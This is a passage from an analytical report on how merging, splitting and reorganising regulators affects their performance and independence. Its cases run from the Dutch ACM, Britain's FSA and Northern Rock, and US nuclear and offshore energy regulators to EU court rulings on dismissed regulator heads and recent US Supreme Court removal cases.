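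The merger left ACM with its predecessors' powers unchanged, so for its first 16 months it had to follow different procedures in different industries. A law that took effect in August 2014 set common deadlines and let ACM use information from one kind of case in another. Ofcom, by contrast, had a new Communications Act when it opened, which is probably one reason firms noticed a more consistent approach so soon.

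By 2015, 65% of staff had taken part in an organisation-wide project, and about 40% had worked on another directorate's case. Staff on consumer cases could now draw on the competition authority's economists, and those who understood telephone network access could advise on railway access. KWINK groep could not say whether this met expectations, because nobody had quantified the expected gains.

Competition enforcement weakened, at least in the visible figures. ACM started fewer cartel investigations than its predecessor and issued fewer cartel decisions and fines. In its first two years it penalised no company for abusing a dominant position. *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication that rates competition authorities, lowered ACM's rating by half a star. ACM was deliberately using more warning letters and conversations with firms, and prioritising cases in which consumers lost most.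 The consultants considered its detection methods professional, but could not tell whether there were fewer cartels, companies were hiding them better, or ACM was missing more. They recommended that ACM study whether its gentler methods still deterred firms.

Legal deadlines may be part of the explanation. ACM met all of them, including the 28-day limit for assessing a proposed company merger. Cartel investigations have no such deadline, and ACM had also dropped its predecessors' internal targets for their length. Its energy directorate warned that new statutory tasks were using up its staff. A merged regulator that is short of people cannot refuse to set a network tariff, but outsiders will not notice if it postpones an unannounced investigation. The enforcement figures fit this explanation, though budget cuts could have produced the same pattern in three separate regulators. Even so, ACM's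 cartel investigations were on average shorter than those in Germany, France and Britain.

Relations with other bodies also suffered a little. More than two and a half years after the merger, most of the old regulators' cooperation agreements still carried the old names, though they remained in force. Some other Dutch regulators found ACM slower and more formal to deal with than its predecessors.

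### The Financial Services Authority and Northern Rock

Britain's largest merger of regulators began in 1997, when the new Labour government decided to put nearly all financial regulation into one body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA took over bank supervision from the Bank of England in 1998. By December 2001, when it received its full powers, it had also absorbed the regulators of building societies, insurers, fund managers and stockbrokers. In 2007 the National Audit Office urged it to streamline its processes and find out how much its different activities cost.

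In September 2007, customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock to withdraw their savings. The bank had financed its mortgages largely by borrowing on the financial markets, and when those markets froze it had to ask the Bank of England for emergency help. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

A month later the FSA published the findings of its internal audit, which concluded that supervisors had engaged too little with Northern Rock and that their managers had not checked the quality of their work. The team was too small, its members changed too often, and they had not made full use of the information they had about the bank's risks.

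Critics blamed the merger, which had left the FSA to check both that banks were sound and that they treated their customers fairly. Mistreated customers complain to newspapers and MPs, but a bank with fragile funding makes good profits and draws no complaints until it fails. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, concluded in 2009 that the regulator had given too much weight to the treatment of customers. The merger had also taken bank supervision away from the Bank of England, which still had to decide whether to lend to banks in an emergency.

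But specialist supervisors had failed as well. Barings collapsed in 1995 because of a single trader's losses while the Bank of England was supervising it. America had several bank supervisors in 2008 and lost far more banks than Britain, including thrifts under the OTS, which supervised little else. No Australian bank failed in that crisis, although Australia's regulator, APRA, was the product of a merger. But APRA was responsible only for the soundness of firms, and a separate commission oversaw how they treated customers. Disruption from the merger is also an unlikely cause, since the FSA had supervised banks for nine years by the time of the run.

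The internal audit described too few staff, high turnover and inattentive managers, which are problems any regulator can have, merged or not. The merger probably made it easier to neglect Northern Rock, because the FSA had so many other responsibilities, but the evidence does not show that a separate bank supervisor would have acted in time.

Parliament split the Financial Services Authority, and on 1 April 2013 a new Prudential Regulation Authority at the Bank of England took over supervising banks and insurers. The rest of it became the Financial Conduct Authority, legally the same company under a new name. Banks now had two supervisors, and from 2015 many also dealt with a Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the networks that carry card payments and bank transfers. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the payments regulator and move most of its work into the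 Financial Conduct Authority, because firms had complained about answering to three bodies. The change needed legislation, and the payments regulator was to keep its powers until that passed.

### Which tasks fit together

The law professors Hyman and Kovacic (2014), in *Why Who Does What Matters*, ask which agency should do what. Kovacic once chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles both competition and consumer protection. In their work on agency design, they have studied how an agency's mix of tasks and purposes affects its decisions. On this view, whether mergers work is too broad a question, since a merger that suits one pair of tasks may harm another. Camacho and Glicksman, also legal scholars, similarly attribute some disappointing reorganisations to mismatches that planners might have avoided by asking whether different functions need different arrangements.

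Ofcom's tasks fitted together fairly well. A company that wants to send television to mobile phones needs spectrum, a network and permission to broadcast, so it helps if the same officials understand all three. The aims also seldom conflict, since a decision that makes better use of the airwaves rarely harms telephone customers.

ACM's tasks draw on the same knowledge, mainly the economics of markets with few competitors, but run on different timetables. Sector regulators write detailed rules for a few firms in advance, to a legal deadline, while competition officials look for secret agreements after the fact and can take years. The biggest gain from such a merger is expertise, but the work without deadlines needs a protected budget or staff quota. The freedom to move staff between areas of work was one of the merger's attractions, but KWINK groep found no sign that ACM had yet moved many.

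The FSA's two main tasks concerned the same firms but called for different skills, and their aims could conflict. For example, ordering a weak bank to compensate customers it misled takes away capital the bank may need to survive. A single regulator can weigh the two aims in private, which is quicker. With two regulators, the disagreement is more likely to become public, and each regulator has a head whose reputation depends on one of the aims.

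Good management can partly make up for a poor fit. Ofcom put its headquarters staff in one new building and mixed them in project teams, and focus groups two and a half years later showed that they were fairly well integrated. ACM's staff, by contrast, still found information mostly by asking colleagues, because it was spread across several incompatible systems. ACM was already planning to replace one of these, its case management system.

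On these grounds the payments regulator should fit easily into the Financial Conduct Authority, because the two bodies have similar aims and regulate many of the same firms. The danger is closer to what the radio company described at Ofcom. Card fees matter a great deal to shopkeepers, but in a much larger organisation they will have to compete for attention with pensions, insurance and consumer credit.

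## Splitting safety from promotion in nuclear and offshore energy

Work on pensions may crowd out work on card fees at the Financial Conduct Authority, but the agency isn't expected to increase pension sales. Some regulators have had to promote the industry they oversee. Until 1975, the American body that checked the safety of nuclear reactors also had a duty to encourage firms to build them. Until October 2011, a single American agency both inspected offshore oil rigs and leased the seabed to oil companies.

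Critics of giving one body both duties argue that it drifts towards the industry. Promotion brings results that a minister can announce, such as a new reactor, whereas successful safety work means that no accident happens. The officials who promote the industry also depend on its goodwill, and they lose some of it whenever a colleague refuses a licence. Over the years, they argue, the body refuses fewer licences and its inspectors learn which findings are unwelcome. These critics propose splitting the body, so that the people who can shut a plant gain nothing from the industry's growth.

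This argument doesn't explain why the agency would neglect safety rather than promotion. Management scholars have long held that an agency with conflicting goals tends to favour one and neglect the others, but Christopher Carrigan points out in *Structured to Fail* (2012), a doctoral thesis that later became a book, that they make few predictions about which goal it will neglect. If the agency regularly neglects safety, something must be pushing it that way, such as a government that wants cheap energy. A split does not remove that pressure, and the safety officials may still face it in their new agency.

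### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both developing and licensing civilian nuclear power. By the early 1970s, critics had been saying for years that its rules were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research and promotion went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy three years later.

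The NRC opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff, who had worked under their own director since 1961. The Act kept the AEC's rules and licences in force. The first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner, and the AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, carried on as before. The transfer maintained continuity very well, but keeping the same rules and staff also preserves habits that a reform is meant to change.

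In the early 1970s the AEC held long hearings on whether emergency cooling would work if a reactor's biggest pipe burst, and the NRC's engineers inherited the habit of worrying mainly about that kind of accident. They paid less attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, although a study that the AEC had begun and the NRC published in 1975 found that these contributed more to the risk of a meltdown.

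On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Much the same thing had happened at a plant in Ohio in 1977, but it caused no damage because the reactor was running at low power. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, had pressed for action on the Ohio incident, but the NRC did not clearly warn other plants in time.

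President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had at times put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. A second inquiry, which the NRC commissioned from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, put more of the blame on weak management. Both recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more power through a 1980 reorganisation plan.

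The Three Mile Island accident came only four years after the split, and the AEC had trained most of the NRC's staff, so the accident is a poor test of the long-term effects of separation. It does show that the split alone had not changed how the regulator worked. After the accident, the NRC became much more demanding and ordered a long list of changes at existing plants. Public alarm probably explains that shift better than the 1974 Act.

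### The break-up of the Minerals Management Service

Until 1982, the Bureau of Land Management sold US offshore leases, while the US Geological Survey supervised them and collected the royalties. The two agencies fought over jurisdiction, and applications piled up. An independent commission also found that the government was failing to collect royalties it was owed and to stop oil theft. To fix these problems, Interior Secretary James Watt combined the offshore work and royalty collection in a new Minerals Management Service (MMS), with the support of the House Appropriations Committee.

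On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. On 19 May, while the well was still leaking, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the department would divide the Minerals Management Service (MMS) into three because its missions conflicted. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, from the environmental group NRDC, credits an independent commission with recommending the split, but Salazar announced it before President Obama had set up that commission.

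Some of the three parts were easier to separate than others. The revenue collection office opened on 1 October 2010 with its staff largely intact, because it had few ties to the rest of MMS. Leasing and safety shared so much work that dividing them took until October 2011. A single environmental study, for example, might inform both the decision to lease an area and the rules for drilling there. Leasing went to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, and inspection went to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

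The evidence that MMS had become too close to the industry came mainly from its own department's inspector general. One set of investigations found that nine employees had accepted meals, trips and golf outings from oil companies, but they worked on a programme that collected royalties in oil instead of cash. Another found that inspectors at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted lunches and hunting trips. One employee there explained that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. These ties are a reason for worry, but splitting the agency does not remove them, because the inspectors take their friendships to the new bureau. The investigators also found that the gifts in Lake Charles had stopped in 2007.

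MMS was also short of inspectors. A review by the department in September 2010 counted 55 for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, compared with about one for every five in the Pacific. Congress later allowed higher pay for engineers and larger inspection fees on operators, neither of which required breaking up MMS. The new safety bureau was also slow to change its methods. In 2016 GAO reported that the bureau was still investigating incidents under procedures from before the spill.

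### Whether the combination was to blame

Carrigan's study of MMS treats its two alleged conflicts separately. The first was between collecting revenue and policing rigs, since more oil meant more royalties. He found little sign that this conflict had affected inspectors. In 2008, 69% of MMS's engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana, but only 0.4% of its accounting and budget staff did, and most of the rest were in Colorado. The two groups' computer systems were not fully linked, and when offshore staff found errors in a company's production figures, they often failed to tell the people who collected the royalties. These failures make it less likely that inspectors were neglecting safety to raise revenue.

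Critics also objected that MMS could keep some lease income to fund itself. But that money came from rents on leases that were not yet producing oil, and Congress fixed the amount in advance. If anything, wanting more rent would have given MMS a reason to withhold drilling permits. The income also helped to stop a long fall in the offshore budget. For most of MMS's existence, Congress and auditors focused their criticism on its revenue side, while politicians praised its offshore side.

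The second conflict, between leasing and safety, was harder to dismiss because the two groups worked closely together. Carrigan puts much of the responsibility on politicians. From the mid-1990s, Congress and successive presidents pushed for more offshore drilling, encouraged regulators to cooperate with firms and loosened bans on exploration. Opinion polls suggested the public agreed. Shortly before the explosion, Obama remarked that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills". Carrigan doubts that a separate safety agency would have behaved very differently under that pressure, and expects that an agency resisting it would have faced complaints that it was out of control.

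He also tested the general claim with scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. The part of the score he used rated, from 0 to 100, how well a programme met its goals. Carrigan averaged the results for 1,062 programmes to get one figure for each of 144 agencies:

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
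| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies that mixed regulation with other work scored about nine points below the rest, and the gap remained when Carrigan allowed for their funding and political leanings. This partly supports the conventional view. But the mixed agencies scored almost the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on their others (48.2). If they had been sacrificing regulation to promotion, their regulatory score would probably be clearly lower. Carrigan thinks they did worse partly because of confusion about goals and partly because they have harder jobs, which need a lot of coordination.

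The scores are a rough measure. The Cato Institute's favourable review of the later book notes that the executive branch was assessing its own work, and agencies with more conservative leanings did better under a Republican president. An agency could also meet its goals because they were easy. The comparison covers different agencies over the same years, so it cannot show what happened to any of them after a split.

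Carrigan's MMS case has weak points too. Spills were at historically low levels until the agency's last year, but he acknowledges that this does not prove regulation was sound, since a blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon is rare under good and bad regulators alike. Praise from Congress is weak evidence because Congress wanted more drilling. He also concedes that a split could help if it shielded safety officials from political pressure. It may do so modestly, because two agencies, like Britain's two financial regulators, are more likely than one to disagree in public.

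His own theoretical model gives some support to the split. In the model, a politician with two goals can assign them to one agency or two. A single agency can shift people between tasks as conditions change, but may misjudge how much the politician cares about each goal. Two agencies know their goals but cannot move staff as freely. A single agency becomes the better choice as the politician puts more weight on achieving both goals together. It becomes a worse choice as misjudgement becomes more likely, and generally when outside events affect the two goals differently. The move into deep water looks like such an event, because it opened up more oil while making wells harder to control.

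### Merging leasing and safety again

In 2026 the Interior Department reversed the most difficult part of the split. It announced in April that it would merge the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). The department promised better coordination and said that every existing safety standard would remain, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering journal. In Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), energy lawyer Jim Noe said that people had talked of reuniting the bureaus since 2011, and that the aim was efficiency and had nothing to do with pressure from the oil industry.

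Carrigan predicted in 2012 that separating leasing from safety might bring back the quarrels of the 1970s, so the department has some grounds for the merger. But the merger reunites the two tasks whose conflict he took most seriously, at a time when the government again wants more drilling. In July, two senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight (*Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, Office of Representative Jared Huffman, 2026). In August, the new body's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that he was moving to Halliburton (Patteson, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, 2026). Halliburton had cemented the Deepwater Horizon well. His move is not evidence for or against the merger, since people can move between an industry and its regulator however the regulator is organised.

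### Japan after Fukushima

Japan tried to use the law to control the movement of officials between regulating and promoting nuclear power, at least within government. Its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the two, so a NISA inspector might soon work for people whose policy depended on keeping reactors open. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the power companies had captured their regulators.

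In August 2011, Japan's government first planned to merge NISA with an advisory safety commission inside the environment ministry. Parliament went further in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened that September. It is attached to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions. Most of its first staff came from NISA, as the NRC's had come from the AEC. The law barred staff from transferring back to ministries that promote nuclear power, although it allowed exceptions during the first five years.

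This "no-return" rule gives inspectors less reason to please their former bosses, an effect that a new name or a new parent ministry does not have. It also makes a government career less attractive to specialists by closing off some of the jobs they could otherwise have taken. The rule does not remove the loyalties that officials bring with them. In 2022, former economy ministry officials held all three top posts in the authority's secretariat.

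Japan also had to strengthen the authority's expertise. NISA had relied on a separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, for much of its technical analysis. The authority absorbed that body in March 2014, a decade before France merged its nuclear experts and inspectors. Having its own engineers made the authority less dependent on outside advice, including advice from the companies it regulated.

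The authority has behaved differently from NISA. It issued tougher standards in 2013 and applied them to existing reactors, and no reactor restarted under them until August 2015. In 2024 it refused permission for a reactor at Tsuruga because of a possible active fault beneath it, the first refusal under the new rules. This is better evidence for separation than anything from the American cases. But it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the split, because Parliament gave the authority stronger powers at the same time and the public would hardly have tolerated a lenient regulator after Fukushima.

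As the memory of the accident faded, the economy ministry regained some control over reactors without a reorganisation. In 2023 Parliament moved the rule limiting how long reactors may operate from the nuclear safety law to an electricity law that the ministry administers. The authority approved the change by four votes to one. It can still check whether an ageing reactor is safe, but the ministry now decides how much longer the reactor may run.

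### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

In the US, the influence of the department that promotes nuclear energy over the NRC has grown much faster. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Supporters of reform in both parties thought the NRC was too slow for the new kinds of reactor that developers wanted to build. In May 2025 President Trump went further, ordering the NRC in Executive Order 14300 to reorganise, rewrite its regulations and decide on reactor designs within 18 months.

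*How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes what followed, partly from anonymous interviews. Energy Department officials joined a steering board overseeing the reforms. The White House fired a Democratic commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and a Republican, Annie Caputo, resigned soon afterwards, citing family reasons. Three people who knew of a White House meeting she had attended said a presidential aide had made clear that the energy secretary was in charge. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that an Energy Department lawyer had spoken of the NRC "rubber-stamping" reactors that the energy and defence departments had approved. Another person familiar with the conversation said the lawyer had only proposed that the agencies do their reviews at the same time.

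The White House also began reviewing the NRC's draft rules under a February 2025 order covering all independent agencies. If the two cannot agree on a significant rule, the president decides. Steve Burns, a former NRC chairman, complained that the public now sees a draft only after the White House has approved it. The reviews have sometimes caused delays, despite the administration's aim of speed. The commissioners were ready to publish a rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still waiting the following February.

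Changes to radiation protection show how the Energy Department can influence the regulator without giving it an order. For decades both bodies had required exposure to be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it was already below the legal limits. In January 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, dropped the principle for his department, partly to advance its talks with the NRC about relaxing the NRC's standards. In July the NRC proposed replacing the principle with fixed thresholds. The executive order had already told the NRC to reconsider it, so the department's change was probably not decisive. But before 2025 the department, which promotes nuclear power, would have had to argue for a weaker rule from outside.

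Many staff had already left the NRC in the year before it announced its reorganisation on 4 February 2026, with a target of the end of September. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) called the reorganisation the most significant since 1987. In May Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, including many senior experts, and had hired 59 (Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026)).

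GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2026) found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Some of the loss therefore came before the executive order, and competition from industry also contributed. Congress had given the NRC new powers in 2024 to hire people directly and pay them more, but by July 2026 the agency had used neither, though it had paid bonuses to 18 people. Officials gave the reorganisation as one reason for the delay. The NRC's senior manager, Michael King, had argued that a clear plan would help to recruit and keep staff, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC reorganization update*. But the reorganisation seems to have held recruitment back while it was being planned.

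On 18 September Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the NRC, wrote to its new chairman, Ho Nieh. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), said that the NRC had completed the reorganisation and was also changing 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. They asked what baseline data it would use to judge the effects on safety, what results would lead it to restore a rule, and which inspections it had postponed to make time for the work. Without answers, nobody will be able to tell later whether the reforms contributed to a rise or fall in safety problems.

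Nieh rejects the charge that the NRC has lost its independence. In June he said that "independence does not mean isolation" and that the demand for power required faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *Independence does not mean isolation*). Much of the 1974 legal structure survives. The NRC is still a separate body, its commissioners still vote on licences, and the Energy Department cannot formally instruct them. But three officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House, and the president's final say over significant rules is undisputed.

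The NRC is also reducing the role of the expert committee it inherited from the AEC. In November 2026 it announced a rule that will confine the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to significant safety issues, especially new kinds of reactor, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, and there is a sensible case for not using experts' time on familiar designs. But fewer people outside the NRC's management may then see a problem that looks routine, as a stuck valve did in 1977.

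Congress may yet strengthen the NRC. Finan (2026) writes in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that in September a House committee unanimously approved six bills on subjects including the NRC's staffing, transparency and independent technical review. Burns, the former NRC chairman, thinks the real test of the agency's judgment will be how it handles a reactor design that the Energy Department or the military has already approved.

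## Reorganisation as a way to remove or control a regulator

The White House dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but in many countries a government cannot legally dismiss the head of a regulator at will. The head serves a fixed term, often five or six years. Disagreement with ministers is not a legal ground for ending the term early, which the law allows only in a few cases, such as a criminal conviction or long illness.

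Rules that protect a regulator's head from dismissal stop working once the office is abolished. A government with a majority in parliament can pass a law that abolishes the regulator and gives its work to a new body. The old head leaves without anyone having to prove misconduct, and the government chooses the successor. The regulator's independence can suffer even when its legal powers, open cases and most of its staff pass smoothly to the new body. Other regulators may also become more careful about annoying ministers.

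The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on this manoeuvre twice, in a Hungarian case and a Spanish one.

### Hungary's data protection supervisor

Until the end of 2011, a single official, the Data Protection Supervisor, enforced data protection law in Hungary. András Jóri began a six-year term in the post on 29 September 2008. Parliament could force the supervisor out early only by a two-thirds majority and on limited grounds, including a conflict of interest, failure to do the job for more than 90 days or a false declaration of assets.

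Parliament then replaced the supervisor with a National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information. A transitional provision of the new constitution ended Jóri's term two years and nine months early, when the constitution took effect on 1 January 2012. On the prime minister's proposal, the president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to head the new authority for nine years.

The European Commission took Hungary to court under a 1995 EU directive that required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Commission v Hungary* (2014), Hungary argued that independence meant freedom from instructions in daily work, which both the old supervisor, Jóri, and the new authority had. It also argued that the directive gave no individual a right to keep the job, and that a change of model was an objective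 reason to end a term because member states could choose how to organise their authorities. Hungary added that Jóri had opposed the new model and did not want to lead the new authority.

The Court rejected these arguments. If a government could end a regulator's term early, the regulator would be under threat throughout the term. This might lead to what the Court called "prior compliance", in which the regulator does what the government wants without being told. The Court did not need evidence that Jóri had done this, because the risk was enough. Hungary was free to change its model, but it had to adopt transitional rules that let Jóri serve the full term.

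Hungary also argued that the two bodies were fundamentally different. The Court replied that their tasks were essentially identical, and pointed out that Hungarian law required the new authority to take over the supervisor's open files. This requirement protected people with pending complaints, but it also became evidence that the new authority was continuing the supervisor's work.

Hungary's strongest argument was that the hope of a second term could also tempt a regulator to please the government, yet nobody thought that renewable terms breached the directive. The Court did not answer this directly. The usual solution is a single long term, which removes that temptation but keeps an unpopular appointee in place for longer.

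The Court had already ruled against Germany and Austria over the independence of their data protection authorities, but neither case concerned a shortened term (Peers, 2014). The remedy in the Hungarian case was weak. The Court declared that Hungary had broken EU law and refused to exempt Péterfalvi's term from the effects of the judgment. It did not order Jóri's reinstatement, because in a case of this kind the Court only declares the breach and the state must work out how to comply. When the Court ruled in April 2014, less than six months of Jóri's original term remained. Hungary had argued that it could not comply without removing Péterfalvi early, which would repeat the breach. Péterfalvi, whom the government had chosen, was still president of the authority (NAIH) in March 2015 and signed the preface to its *Annual report* (2015).

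### Spain's merged regulator

Spain's reorganisation was much larger. On 7 October 2013 a new National Commission for Markets and Competition (CNMC) replaced eight bodies, including the competition authority and the regulators for telecoms, energy, post, railways and airports. The government wanted economies of scale and a consistent approach across network industries, and hoped to cut costs at a time of austerity.

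In May 2011, Bernardo Lorenzo became president of the telecoms regulator and Xabier Ormaetxea joined its board, both for non-renewable six-year terms. Royal decrees of 11 October 2013 removed them with effect from 7 October. *Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities* (Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero, 2017) reports that members of other boards also lost their seats early, but only Lorenzo and Ormaetxea sued.

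Spain's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the merger was lawful and whether it could cut short the two officials' terms. The court's *Sentencia de 19 de octubre de 2016* (2016), usually called Ormaetxea Garai, held that the merger was lawful but the dismissals were not.

A member state may merge its telecoms regulator with other regulators if the new body is competent, independent, impartial and transparent in its telecoms work, and if firms can appeal against its decisions to an independent body. It may do so before board members' terms end, but it may not dismiss them early merely because of the merger unless it has rules ensuring that their departure does not compromise their independence and impartiality.

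The second answer rested on more specific law than the Hungarian case did. Since 2009 the EU's telecoms directive had allowed a regulator's head or board members to be dismissed only if they no longer met conditions that national law had set in advance. Spanish law listed grounds for removal such as incapacity and serious breach of duty, and a merger was not among them. The Court also considered the role of telecoms regulators, which settle disputes between companies and can control prices and impose obligations on dominant firms. A company that loses a dispute therefore needs to be able to trust that the board members were not worried about losing their jobs.

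Spain could easily have written suitable transitional rules, because it had done so before. When it reformed the same boards in 2011, the law let sitting members stay until their terms expired. The 2013 law had no such provision. Advocate General Yves Bot, who advised the Court on the case, thought similar rules might have made the 2013 reform lawful.

Lorenzo and Ormaetxea got much more from their victory than Jóri did. In January 2017 the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia de 19 de enero de 2017* (2017) annulled both decrees and ordered the state to reinstate the two men with back pay and interest. They had sued over their own dismissals in a national court, which could cancel the decrees, whereas in the Hungarian case the Commission had sued the state. But they did not take their seats on the CNMC's regulatory chamber until September 2017, according to CNMC (2017). By then the new board had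 been deciding cases without them for almost four years, and their original terms would have ended four months earlier.

The rulings protect members' terms of office but do little to stop a government from changing a regulator's powers or filling vacant seats with sympathetic people. Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero report that only one of the five members of the CNMC's competition chamber had worked at the old competition authority. The Spanish press accused the government of choosing members for their politics. With the merger, the government also took over the energy regulator's power to set electricity network tariffs. In September 2016 the European Commission formally asked Spain to give that power to the CNMC.

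At that time, EU law did not protect the heads of competition authorities as it did the heads of telecoms regulators. In Poland, for example, the prime minister could dismiss the head of the competition office without restriction.

Osborne Clarke's *Spain* reported that in early 2017 the government announced a likely split of the CNMC into two independent regulators, which would undo the merger. The CNMC was still one body when Lorenzo and Ormaetxea joined that September.

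EU lawmakers have since tightened the telecoms rule. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018) requires the conditions for dismissal to be in national law before the person is appointed, so a government cannot add new ones during that person's term. However, in a 2020 case from Slovakia, the Court held that a government may appoint and dismiss the chair of an energy regulator if the regulator's independence is guaranteed, according to Agence Europe's *Court states European directive on electricity market does not prohibit a government*.

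### Mexico's telecoms regulator

Mexico has no equivalent of the EU Court, but its trade treaty with the United States and Canada (the USMCA) influenced how it abolished its telecoms regulator, the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT). The constitutional amendment that ended the data protection authority, INAI, also ended IFT. Expansión's *Las funciones del IFT pasarán a dos organismos descentralizados* (2024) reports that Ricardo Monreal, the ruling party's leader in the lower house, said legislators had changed the bill to avoid a clash with the treaty. IFT's technical functions would go to a decentralised body, which in Mexican law is more separate from ministers than an ordinary department.

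Under a law of July 2025, the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency, part of President Claudia Sheinbaum's government, makes policy, and a new Telecommunications Regulatory Commission (CRT), attached to the agency, is the technical regulator. The president appoints the CRT's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Competition powers in telecoms went to another body. Pérez-Llorca's *Reconfiguration of the Telecommunications Sector* (2025) explains that the CRT has the same legal status as a regulator created in 1996, with technical autonomy, and that the government chose this form to meet Article 18.17 of the treaty.

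The treaty seems to have preserved a separate regulator but not an autonomous one. Part of the reason may be that Article 18.17, as Mexico Business News' *Telecom Reform Published; IFT to Be Dissolved* describes it, requires independence from the companies that provide telecoms services. A regulator that answers to the president could meet that requirement. Wikipedia's *Telecommunications Regulatory Commission* describes a broader requirement, that Mexico must have an independent and autonomous regulator, and calls the CRT's independence partial. On either reading, a trade treaty gives displaced commissioners no court in which to claim their jobs back, whereas the Spanish board members had one.

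Mexico handled the practical side of the transition much better for telecoms than for data protection. IFT kept working until the CRT's commissioners were in place, and ceased to exist on 17 October 2025. Applications in progress moved to the CRT and existing certificates stayed valid, according to IB-Lenhardt's *IFT Officially Dissolved* (2025). CAICT's *Mexico* reports that the law suspended approval applications for five days and other procedures for fifteen, compared with 90 days for people appealing to INAI's successors. The CRT's internal regulations, which give decision-making officials their legal powers, appeared on 25 November, according to Access Partnership's *Telecommunications in Mexico* (2025). A company with a pending application therefore lost little, but all five people deciding the application now owed their appointment to the same president.

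### Dismissing American commissioners

An American president no longer needs a reorganisation to remove the heads of most regulatory commissions. Congress allowed presidents to dismiss the members of dozens of them only on limited grounds, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without citing any of these grounds. A district court ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case.

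On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority read the Constitution as giving "the executive power" to the president alone. The majority reasoned that officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to remove them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies in federal court, and the majority counted all of this as executive power. The Court therefore overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the protection from removal on the theory that the FTC's work was closer to that of a legislature or a court.

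Justice Sonia Sotomayor, for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be an exception. On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that, in that case, the administration had not let a governor Trump wanted to dismiss argue her case.

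The Slaughter ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now dismiss the members of dozens of commissions. Congress can still reorganise these bodies, and may have more reason to. Lawmakers who gave an agency wide powers because it was independent may want to take some back, though Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto such a bill. Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners, or a vote from the minority party, before a commission can act. Either rule would limit the president's control but make the commission slower and easier to paralyse.

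### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which inherited the Office of Thrift Supervision's consumer protection powers, is led by a single director instead of a commission. A 2020 Supreme Court decision let presidents dismiss that director at will. Since then, the main disputes have been over the bureau's internal structure and size.

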